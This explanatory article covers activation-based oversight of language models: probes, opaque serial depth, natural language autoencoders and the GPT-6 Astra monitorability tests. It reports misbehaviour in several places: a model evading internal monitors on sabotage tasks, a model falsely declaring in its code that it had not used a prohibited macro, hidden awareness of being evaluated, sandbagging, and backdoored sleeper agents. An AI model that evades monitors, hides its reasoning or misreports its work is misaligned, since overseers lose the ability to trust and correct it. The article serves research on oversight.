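# Adversarial Games on Internal Activations and Oversight Inside the Forward Pass

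## What happens in a forward pass and what an overseer can see

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. A token is the model's unit of text, a word or part of a word. One run of the network from input to prediction is called a forward pass, and it produces a very large number of intermediate values called activations. Most oversight of language models relies on a text monitor, a person or program that judges the input and output text. Oversight inside the forward pass also uses the activations. An activation monitor reads them, and intervention-based oversight changes or stops the computation in response.

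Researchers study this kind of oversight largely through adversarial games, in which one party edits or disguises activations and another must keep the model safe or notice that something is wrong. Companies have also begun to use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes the safeguards around the company's GPT-6 Astra model, mentions activation classifiers added with the earlier GPT-5.6 to catch cyber abuse. How much such a defence can do depends on which numbers exist at each moment and who can change them.

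### One token's path

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many blocks of the same structure. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 blocks. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each one in a table called the embedding. Each vector has a fixed length (2,560 numbers in Gemma 3 4B) and is the start of the residual stream at its token's position.

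The residual stream gets its name from how the layers use it. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

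A block contains two layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward layer, often called an MLP, works on one position at a time. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the residual vector at position p on entry to a block, the arithmetic is:

h′ₚ = hₚ + Attention(h₁, …, hₚ)

h″ₚ = h′ₚ + MLP(h′ₚ)

The vector h″ then enters the next block. In a simplified version of the example, the position of "is" starts with no information about France. An attention layer copies some from the position of "France", and later feed-forward layers turn "capital" plus "France" into numbers that favour "Paris". Because layers write by adding, what an early layer wrote stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and attention heads do this, so an overseer cannot count on finding early content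 intact in the final layers.

After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If only three tokens were possible, with scores of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "a", their probabilities would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. A program outside the network then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, or takes the most probable one. This step is called sampling, and there is no new text to read until it happens. The chosen token is added to the prompt, and the next forward pass begins.

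### Stored keys and values

An attention head computes three shorter vectors from the residual vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on how to individuate language models, likens the key to an index entry that indicates what kind of information a position holds, while the value carries the information itself. The head matches the current position's query against the key at every position so far by taking their dot products, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current position's residual stream.

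The keys and values of past tokens never change once the model has computed them, so the program running the model stores them in the KV cache. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the earlier residual vectors as frozen. For each new token, the model computes only at that token's position and reads the cache. One token therefore influences the next through both the visible word and the stored vectors, and the stored vectors carry far more data. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts their size at 136 kilobytes per token for Gemma 3 4B.

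The cached keys and values all derive from the residual stream. They are fixed projections of the residual vector at the same layer and position, though the keys also depend on the token's place in the text. Qasim and colleagues discarded the cache in six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters and recomputed everything. They got the same 30 tokens each time when the program always chose the top-scoring token. A monitor that covers the residual stream at every layer and position therefore needs no separate access to the cache. Timing matters more for editing. If an overseer alters the residual stream in block 10 during the pass, the keys and values in the blocks above change, and every later token reads the changed versions. If the overseer alters the same vector after the model has stored its keys and values, the edit doesn't affect later tokens unless the cache changes too.

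In a standard transformer, each block's stored vectors feed only the same block at later positions, and from there information travels upward. A result that first appears near the top of the stack can reach the bottom again only as a written token. Looped transformers loosen this restriction by running the same layers more than once before producing a token. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs one stack of 22 layers twice and so behaves like a 44-layer network. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that part of Astra works this way, though OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. The number of loops alone may not determine how deep the computation can go. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the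 bounded depth*, a LessWrong post, argues that some ways of storing keys and values in looped models open extra paths from token to token.

### Concepts as directions

An overseer who has the activations must still interpret them, usually starting from the idea that a concept may correspond to a direction. Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers, and French texts tended to push it along d = (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. The dot product measures how far a given activation points that way. For the activation (3, 1) it is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, and for (2, −1) it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A monitor with a threshold of 1.5 would label the first text French and the second not French. To find the direction, researchers train a probe on labelled examples. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum like the one above.

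The same vector can also be used to edit activations. Adding 2d to the second activation gives (3.2, 0.6), which scores 2.4, so the later layers now work with an activation that resembles one from French text. *GAVEL* (2026), a proposal for rule-based activation monitoring, describes both measuring a concept and steering the model's behaviour.

The correspondence is only approximate, partly because the directions for different concepts are not always perpendicular. If a second concept, cookery, lies along (1, 0), an English text that is strongly about cookery might produce the activation (3, 0), which scores 1.8 on the French direction and sets off a false alarm. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which helps keep directions nearly perpendicular, but they also have many concepts to represent. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain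 about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so the directions those neurons write along cannot all be perpendicular.

Some concepts do not lie along a line. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples, including the days of the week, which several models arrange in a circle. These refute the strong claim that every feature is a direction. The weak claim, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues want researchers to state each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. They cite a case where the choice of feature mattered a great deal. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but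 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".

Directions can also shift during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B by training a classifier on yes/no questions, then told the model that it was opposite day. A few exchanges later, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. They retrained the classifier with opposite-day examples to rule out this effect. The new direction still flipped during a role-played conversation about machine consciousness, on questions such as whether the model has subjective experience, while its scores on basic science questions stayed roughly the same. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the conversation cues the model to play. If so, a monitor that used this direction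 to measure truth would fail in the conversations where an overseer most needs it.

A model may not use a concept that a probe can read from its activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that a successful probe shows only a correlation. The direct test of causation is to remove the direction that represents the concept and see whether the model's output changes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, did this with a direction for "identifies a vulnerability" in a model analysing computer code. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is weak evidence that the direction plays a causal role (p = 0.051).

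### Where an overseer can act

Li and colleagues also rank what an overseer may be shown by how close it is to the computation. The activations are closest, followed by the raw chain of thought (the reasoning that a model writes out as tokens before its answer), then whatever summary of it the provider releases, and finally the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the activations can lose information or add distortion.

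Activations can be calculated from the weights and the full input, so they need not contain facts missing from the text. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states formally that if O is everything visible to the observer, A the activations computed from it and Y the thing to predict, then I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that A adds no information about Y once O is known. An ideal reader of the text would therefore gain nothing from the activations, but actual text monitors are far from ideal and would have to redo much of the model's work to recover what the activations hold. Some also see only part of the input, in which case Gao's result does not apply to them.

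An overseer can read at any of five points, and the options left open differ from one to the next.

| Point | What exists by then | What the overseer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt arrives | The user's text, earlier turns, attached files | Refuse it, or alter it before the model runs |
| Between layers | The residual stream so far, stored keys and values | Abort the pass, or edit activations |
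| Before a token's release | All activations of the pass, the output scores, the chosen token | Withhold the token, draw another, end the answer |
| After the full answer | The whole text, plus any activations the operator saved | Withhold an answer not yet shown, or investigate afterwards |
| Before a tool call runs | The proposed command and everything that led to it | Block it, or ask a person |

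Reading activations alone doesn't change the computation, so a mistaken reading wastes a reviewer's time. Stopping the model interrupts the user's work. Editing changes the activations and lets the model continue, so a mistaken edit may produce a worse answer with no sign that anyone intervened. An overseer can change the computation before it produces a word only by editing between layers.

Waiting for the full text gives the overseer more evidence, but if the answer appears word by word, the user has already read it by the time the check finishes. Tool calls are a natural place to pause because the damage they do, such as deleting a database, may be irreversible, while a harmful sentence can at least be corrected afterward. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company monitors all tool-using work in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour. When the monitor pauses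 a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may get to review the action, but a task running through the API stops.

Checking a task more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Gao calculates that a check with a 5% false positive rate, run ten times during one harmless task, will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of such tasks if its errors are independent. An overseer who checks every token of a long job and stops at the first alarm therefore needs a far lower false positive rate per check than one who checks the finished answer once.

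### Three adversaries

OpenAI's plan for Astra distinguishes harm caused by malicious users from harm caused by the model taking unauthorised actions without a malicious user. Research on activations adds a third opponent that works for the developer. All three are called "adversaries", but a defence against one may do little against another.

In latent adversarial training, the training adversary is an optimisation procedure that the developer runs. It has access to the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change to each activation would alter the output. It edits activations directly, up to a limit called the perturbation budget, while the developer trains the model to behave well despite the edits. The adversary is not used once the model is in use. Within its budget, it can set activations to values that no prompt would produce, so it differs in kind, as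 well as in strength, from a person who can only write prompts.

An outside user who attacks a deployed system normally sees only the released text and any refusals or pauses. The attacker can change the prompt and the attached files, and a third party can plant instructions in a web page that the model will later read. Neither can set activations directly, so they have to search for text that leads the network to compute the activations they want. An adaptive attacker will adjust that search to whatever defence is in place. These limits apply only if the weights stay on the provider's servers. Someone who has downloaded an open model can read and edit every activation and delete the monitor.

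The overseen model becomes an adversary if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its developers did not intend. It has the text in its context, and its later layers read what its earlier layers wrote. It changes its own activations by computing. It does not ordinarily have the monitor's weights or threshold, though documents or tools within its reach might reveal them. Whether a model can deliberately steer its own activations is an empirical question, and *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) claims in its title that models can. A model may also evade a monitor without deliberate control. If a developer penalises the model during training whenever a monitor fires, training can change the activations so that the monitor no longer detects them, even if the model has no plan to evade it. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, testers told the model to evade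 monitoring, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors. Those results chiefly concern monitors that read the chain of thought, and they do not show how well a monitor on activations would have worked.

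## The argument that text shows only the last step

The case for oversight inside the forward pass starts from the order of events: a text monitor has nothing new to read until the activations have settled the odds for the next token. As an argument it has three premises:

1. A model's activations cause its behaviour.
2. Its text reports those activations selectively.
3. Some harm happens as soon as text or an action leaves the system.

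If all three hold, some oversight should act earlier, while the activations are forming. Text monitors would still have many uses, because the conclusion applies only where they would act too late or miss something.

The premise about causes is nearly true by construction, since only the activations and the random draw decide the next token. An overseer needs to know that a recognisable state, such as a plan or a suspicion, causes the behaviour, which is a stronger claim that only experiments can establish. Text is also a cause, since nearly all the tokens in a 1,000-token chain of thought can affect what comes after. "Only the last step" is a fair description of a one-word answer but not of a chain of thought that long, which also shows a thousand intermediate results.

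### Seventeen bits against 65,536

In a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a residual stream of 4,096 16-bit numbers, identifying one token takes at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. One residual vector occupies 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, about 3,900 times as many, and the model computes a new vector after every layer at every position.

The comparison's arithmetic is correct, but it is a poor guide to what a text monitor misses. Most tokens carry far less than 17 bits, because a token that was nearly certain in advance adds little information. In the earlier three-token example, where "Paris" had a probability of about 87%, sampling a token yields only about 0.64 bits on average.

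The 65,536-bit figure overstates the information in the activations by much more, because it measures only the space needed to store them. A 16-bit number holds 16 bits of information only if every possible value is equally likely and something can tell neighbouring values apart. Activations are correlated with one another, most combinations never occur, and later layers respond almost identically to tiny differences.

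How much of the storage is usable depends on who is reading. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Descriptions of under 500 tokens, or at most 8,500 bits at 17 bits per token, were enough to recover 60 to 80% of the variance. Variance isn't a count of bits, and the unexplained 20 to 40% could include a small component that matters a great deal for safety. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that each vector holds thousands of tokens' worth of hidden reasoning. The capacity comparison shows that one token cannot fully copy the model's state, but it doesn't show whether the missing part is dangerous or interesting.

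### Recomputing the activations

The fact behind Gao's result is a harder problem for the argument. In a standard transformer, the text and the weights together determine the activations. Anyone who has the weights, the full prompt and the tokens the model wrote can recompute the activations by running the whole transcript through the network again. The activations at each position depend only on the text up to that position, so later tokens do not change them. Random sampling does not matter either, because the transcript records which tokens were drawn.

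Li and colleagues used this method in their study of code security. They gave the model 200 prompts along with its own earlier reasoning as fixed input, recorded the activations over the first 256 reasoning tokens, and averaged them at each layer. Probes on these averages predicted whether the reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a vulnerability, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But classifiers that used only the text did about as well, so the probes may have picked up little beyond what the model had already written.

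A complete transcript and the model's weights are together enough to reconstruct the computation, so the premise that text leaves things out is wrong in its simplest form. But the transcript alone does not show that computation. Similarly, a person who has a program's source code and input has, in principle, everything needed to know its output, but may have no idea what that output is without running the program. The reader of a transcript has a further difficulty, because rerunning the model produces only more numbers, which someone still has to interpret.

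Recomputation also requires a record that includes hidden instructions, images and tool results, as well as the exact version of the weights, which nearly everyone outside the company lacks. Rounding can matter too. In one toy test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, small numerical differences in the forward pass could change whether Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, answered with an odd or an even number. If a model reasons in activations between tokens, the overseer has to rerun those hidden steps as well.

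The objection that activations can be recomputed from the text fails if someone has edited them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered activations during a run and asked the model whether anything had changed. A clean rerun of the same transcript would produce only the unaltered activations. An overseer who uses steering, or who worries about someone else using it, therefore has to read or save the activations as they occur. If nobody has edited the activations, recomputing them later from the recorded text gives the same evidence, and the only reason to read them live is to act on them before the answer goes out.

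### How much fits between two tokens

The selective-reporting premise is also limited by how much a model can do without writing. A standard transformer can feed a result back to its first layer only as a token, so it must write down some of its reasoning when a task needs a longer chain of dependent steps than its layers can perform in one pass.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. They break the network down into a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each and count the operations along the longest path. Adding four numbers has a depth of two, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and then their sums.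 A small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output has a depth of 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The formal definition uses the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody knows how to find that circuit for a real model, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Gemma 3 4B, the 34-block model from the earlier example, the bound is 6,206 at its maximum context length, and for the 27B version it is 11,662.

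Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream, S the length of the text, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the width raises it by only 5%. Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful operations than the DeepMind team, so the two sets of totals are not comparable. Sheffield and colleagues found no open reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and the depth of open models has grown slowly in recent years. Companies have mostly extended models' reasoning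 by letting them write more, which helps text monitoring.

Other designs could change this quickly. The table combines analyses by Brown-Cohen and colleagues and by Sheffield and colleagues. T is the number of tokens, D is the width of the activations, and the formulas in the first two rows leave out constant factors.

| Design | How information can travel without becoming text | Opaque serial depth |
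|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers of one pass | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | Up through the layers, and along from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Looped transformer | Through the same layers several times | Depth of one loop × number of loops |
| Latent chain of thought | From the top of the stack back to the bottom | Depth of one pass × number of latent steps |
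| Opaque memory kept between runs | Through whatever earlier runs stored | No fixed limit |

If the 32-layer model above took 1,000 steps of latent reasoning, its depth would rise from 2,624 to about 2.6 million. Looping is a smaller change, but Sheffield and colleagues estimate that even doubling the depth equals years of growth under the standard design.

That comparison is relevant to the looping reported in Astra. OpenAI's Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. Several of the safety researchers interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting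 organisation AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

All these figures depend on what counts as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, produces text by revising a draft over several steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if the intermediate drafts count as readable. If they don't, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, which is at most 48 and usually 12 to 16. Sheffield and colleagues use a deliberately permissive rule: a written token counts as interpretable if the model learned it from human-readable data and nobody has changed the system to treat it as a code for something else. The measured depth therefore stays the same even if ordinary training gradually turns the chain of thought into gibberish. They chose this rule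 so that a company could calculate the depth before training starts, and they present the measure as a complement to tests of whether the reasoning is readable.

The depth limit rules out very long hidden computations, but several thousand operations in sequence, each with enormous parallel work beside it, may be enough for a good deal of harmful planning. The best evidence of how much models can do within this limit comes from turning written reasoning off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, without a chain of thought, Astra can do a much larger set of tasks than earlier models, including ones that require an immediate numerical answer. It also cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Task length is not a measure of circuit depth, but if the depth rose by a factor of three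 at most, much of the improvement probably came from using the available layers better. In that case, a company could keep the depth of its models constant and still see more reasoning disappear from the text. OpenAI does not currently plan to offer Astra with reasoning switched off.

### Turning activations into words

The direct way to find out whether models represent things they leave out of their text is to translate their activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built natural language autoencoders to do this. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it from the compressed version, which in this case is a short passage of English.

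Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives an activation from one layer, inserted where a token's embedding would go, and writes a description of it. The second, the activation reconstructor, reads only the description and produces a vector. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by regression, with the original activation as the target. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

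This process fails when it starts from plain copies, because the verbalizer has never seen a middle-layer activation in place of a token and produces nonsense. The Anthropic team therefore first trained both parts on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. This warm-up brought the explained variance to about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. The prompt told Opus 4.5 to focus on what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text, so some of the descriptions' style, and perhaps some bias in their content, comes from the prompt.

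The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so in principle the two parts could settle on a private code that looks like English. To check, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Researchers can also test whether a description picks out something the model uses. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 tends to complete the couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activations,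 only at the end of that line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the steering succeeded only about half the time. In a second test, they replaced "reward" with "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers. This made Opus 4.6 much more likely to give the odd number that the user had asked for. The edit contained no number, so it can't have worked simply by promoting a particular word. Together, the tests make the causal premise more concrete by showing that a plan or an expected reward, described in words, can correspond to a vector that changes what the model writes.

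### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The same team used the method to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. An evaluation loses much of its value if the model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. The team ran Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of the activation at each token, and had another model grade whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as aware if at least one description did. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of 186 hand-graded descriptions.

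Awareness measured this way exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those, the model never mentioned being tested. Awareness in the written text exceeded 5% on only one evaluation, in which the model can blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it.

The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with real use. In 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the coding tool Claude Code, the method flagged two (4%), both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6 or 7% is not clearly above the background, and the count of ten is less certain than it looks. Some flagged examples are also ambiguous because their descriptions refer to the format of a well-known benchmark, such as a "GPQA-style question" or a "swebench task format". A model can recognise a test question's format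 without representing that it is being tested, and the researchers say it was difficult to write a grader that separates the two.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model "believes" it is being tested. The team instead looked at whether the measure moved when it should:

- It was generally higher on evaluations than on ordinary traffic.
- It rose when they steered the model towards a direction for being tested, and fell when they steered it away, on all six evaluations they sampled for this purpose.
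- When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, it fell or stayed the same on every one, though several of the differences were within noise.

The steering result is weaker than it sounds because the test added the direction at every layer, including the one that the verbalizer reads. It therefore mainly confirms that the verbalizer can detect that direction. Rewriting the prompts gives better evidence because it changes only the input. The descriptions can also miss awareness that appears in the text. In the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions revealed, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response several thousand tokens long. The measure is useful for comparing evaluations, but a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model recognised one test in five.

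### When the translation is wrong

Natural language autoencoders also produce false details. A description of a text about Korean historical records may name a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports accuracy of about 64% for general themes and about 24% for specific quotations or numbers. Anyone can catch these errors by comparing the description with the input, but there is no text against which to check a claim about the model's suspicions or intentions.

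Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to themes than to details, and to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, which are more often true. They also look for confirmation elsewhere. When early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions mentioned a Russian-speaking user well before the reply began. The researchers suspected, and then found, training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another case, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

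In a more worrying case, from an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, the model used a macro that its instructions prohibited and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a presumed grader, but its visible output didn't mention this. The Decoder went further in its headline, describing models as "faking their own reasoning traces". Most of the evidence shows models leaving things out of their text, which is enough to defeat a text monitor but doesn't require an intention to deceive.

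A decoder of this kind may also miss some of what the activations represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some representations may be impossible to put into words, at least by the model that holds them. Their example is a model with an implanted backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can find it in its activations. If so, a description that mentions nothing harmful would not prove that the activations are harmless. The researchers do not yet know how common this is.

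### Asking the model

Asking the model what is going on inside it would take much less work. Ferrara tested this approach on eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, from seven model families. Ferrara gave each model an ordinary benchmark question, changed one internal object (such as the residual stream at one layer, or an attention head), and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Because the experimenter made the change, the right answer is known, which is rare in research on introspection.

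Ferrara paired each altered run with a sham run in which nothing had changed, because a model that always answers yes would catch every intervention. Across 11,216 pairs, the models' answers separated altered runs from shams with an AUROC of about 0.5007, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Any real advantage over guessing was smaller than 0.15 percentage points.

The models' activations contained information about the intervention. In the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the intervention's strength, a linear probe detected it with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, against 50% by chance. The probe's errors disappeared in deeper layers, including the last layer before the model writes its answer. A model fine-tuned to report this kind of change classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, on directions it had not seen in training. Developers can therefore train a model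 to report such changes, at least for this one task. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it reported lower confidence after an intervention, and that confidence distinguished altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647.

Ferrara draws a broad lesson for oversight that relies on what models write about themselves, including chain-of-thought monitoring, but the experiment supports a narrower one. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a model to mention an artificial push to the residual stream, whereas a chain of thought is part of how the model solves the problem. A model could fail to report the push and still write down most of its reasoning. The models were also small. Ferrara cites earlier work by Lindsey in which a large model sometimes noticed an injected concept and occasionally named it, with no false alarms in 100 sham trials. The control that rules out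 answers based on general damage, which uses random changes matched for how much they disrupt the output, was fully in place for only one of the eight models. This gap matters less because the models did not appear to succeed.

### What happened to Astra's chain of thought

The largest body of evidence on whether written reasoning is useful to a monitor comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Astra carried out tasks, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, acted as the monitor and answered questions about what Astra had done. In some tasks the testers planted a hint and asked Sol whether it had affected Astra's answer. In others they asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether its work had a certain property, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. Sol saw either the chain of thought alone, the actions and final output alone, or everything.

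A monitor's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. The tests use this measure from *Monitoring Monitorability*. A monitor that catches 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of reasoning when the monitor read only the chain of thought. It also generally scored lower when the monitor saw everything, as OpenAI's does in practice. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote an empty or nearly empty chain of thought, or left out the evidence that the monitor needed. In three of the test environments, most of the gap closed when longer reasoning from Astra was compared with equally long reasoning from Sol. This did not happen in two others,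 one on destructive actions and one on health questions accompanied by a patient's opinion. In those two, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared independent of it.

The monitor did better on Astra than on Sol when it saw only the actions and final output. This was partly a real improvement, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the planted information. But in a test where both models leaked confidential figures, Astra scored better because it hid the leak less skilfully.

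OpenAI has not established why the chain of thought became less informative. Sheffield and colleagues consider a deeper architecture a plausible contributor. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes do not explain a related trend, Astra's greater ability to control the form of its reasoning on request, but that is a different measurement, so the two positions are compatible. OpenAI also concedes much of the case for reading activations. It concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought and lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

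### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

The Astra results are about monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can detect some behaviour from what it is shown. This is different from faithfulness, which is whether a chain of thought reflects the computation that produced the answer. Li and colleagues report two cases in which evidence for one property is not evidence for the other.

In the security study, the earlier test of removing a direction gave borderline evidence that the reasoning was faithful, but monitoring failed anyway. A jury of three language models received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and even the correct answer, and graded the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses correctly 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across the three models tested, it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect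 analyses as incorrect. In one case it accepted a technically impossible claim about a buffer overflow. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. Much of the problem therefore lay with the jury, which would have struggled to grade even faithful reasoning.

In the second study, by contrast, Li and colleagues added hints attributed to an authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed on a small, balanced set of cases. But seven analyses of the activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the behaviour, so nobody could check whether the written reasoning reflected it. A simple rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor. The monitor's success is therefore no evidence that the reasoning had helped, let alone that it was faithful.

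Proving a chain of thought unfaithful is therefore not enough to show that text monitoring fails. A model might give a false account of how it decided to delete a file and still write "I will delete the file". Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought can be too technical for the monitor to judge. A provider's summary may also drop the hesitations and corrections that a monitor would use to judge the model's confidence, so results from tests on raw reasoning don't carry over to summaries.

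### What has to happen before release

The premise about release holds for irreversible harms but not for mistakes that someone can still correct. Even when the harm is immediate, a provider can prevent it without using activations, by holding back a finished answer or a proposed command until a text monitor has checked it. The check then happens before release, as the premise requires, though it adds some delay.

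Monitoring activations is necessary only if waiting for the text would not help. The clearest candidate is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. OpenAI notes that poor work on a safety test looks much the same whether the model failed honestly or on purpose, so a monitor that sees only the actions can't distinguish the two. The chain of thought would normally help, but if the model can do the task with an empty one, delaying the answer doesn't help, and the activations may contain the only available evidence.

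Natural language autoencoders can't supply that evidence for every token as the model runs. Describing a single activation takes about 500 generated tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. They use the method for audits before a model's release, when an investigator has time to follow up strange descriptions and discard any that prove to be invented. A monitor that has to produce a result before the next token appears needs a method that uses far less compute, such as a probe, which can detect only what it was trained to detect.

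## How monitors read activations and how they compare with text monitors

A probe adds very little computation, because the model has already produced the activations the probe reads. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study the intermediate layers of neural networks, and safety researchers later adapted them as monitors. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied linear probes to models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Monitoring a commercial product is harder, because almost everything the monitor checks is harmless and real misuse can look a lot like legitimate work.

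### Building a probe

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The team started with a set of prompts, each labeled 1 for an attack or 0 for a harmless request. If every attack contains computer code and none of the harmless prompts do, the probe will learn to detect code. The team therefore included "hard negatives", harmless prompts that resemble attacks. These are common in cybersecurity because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

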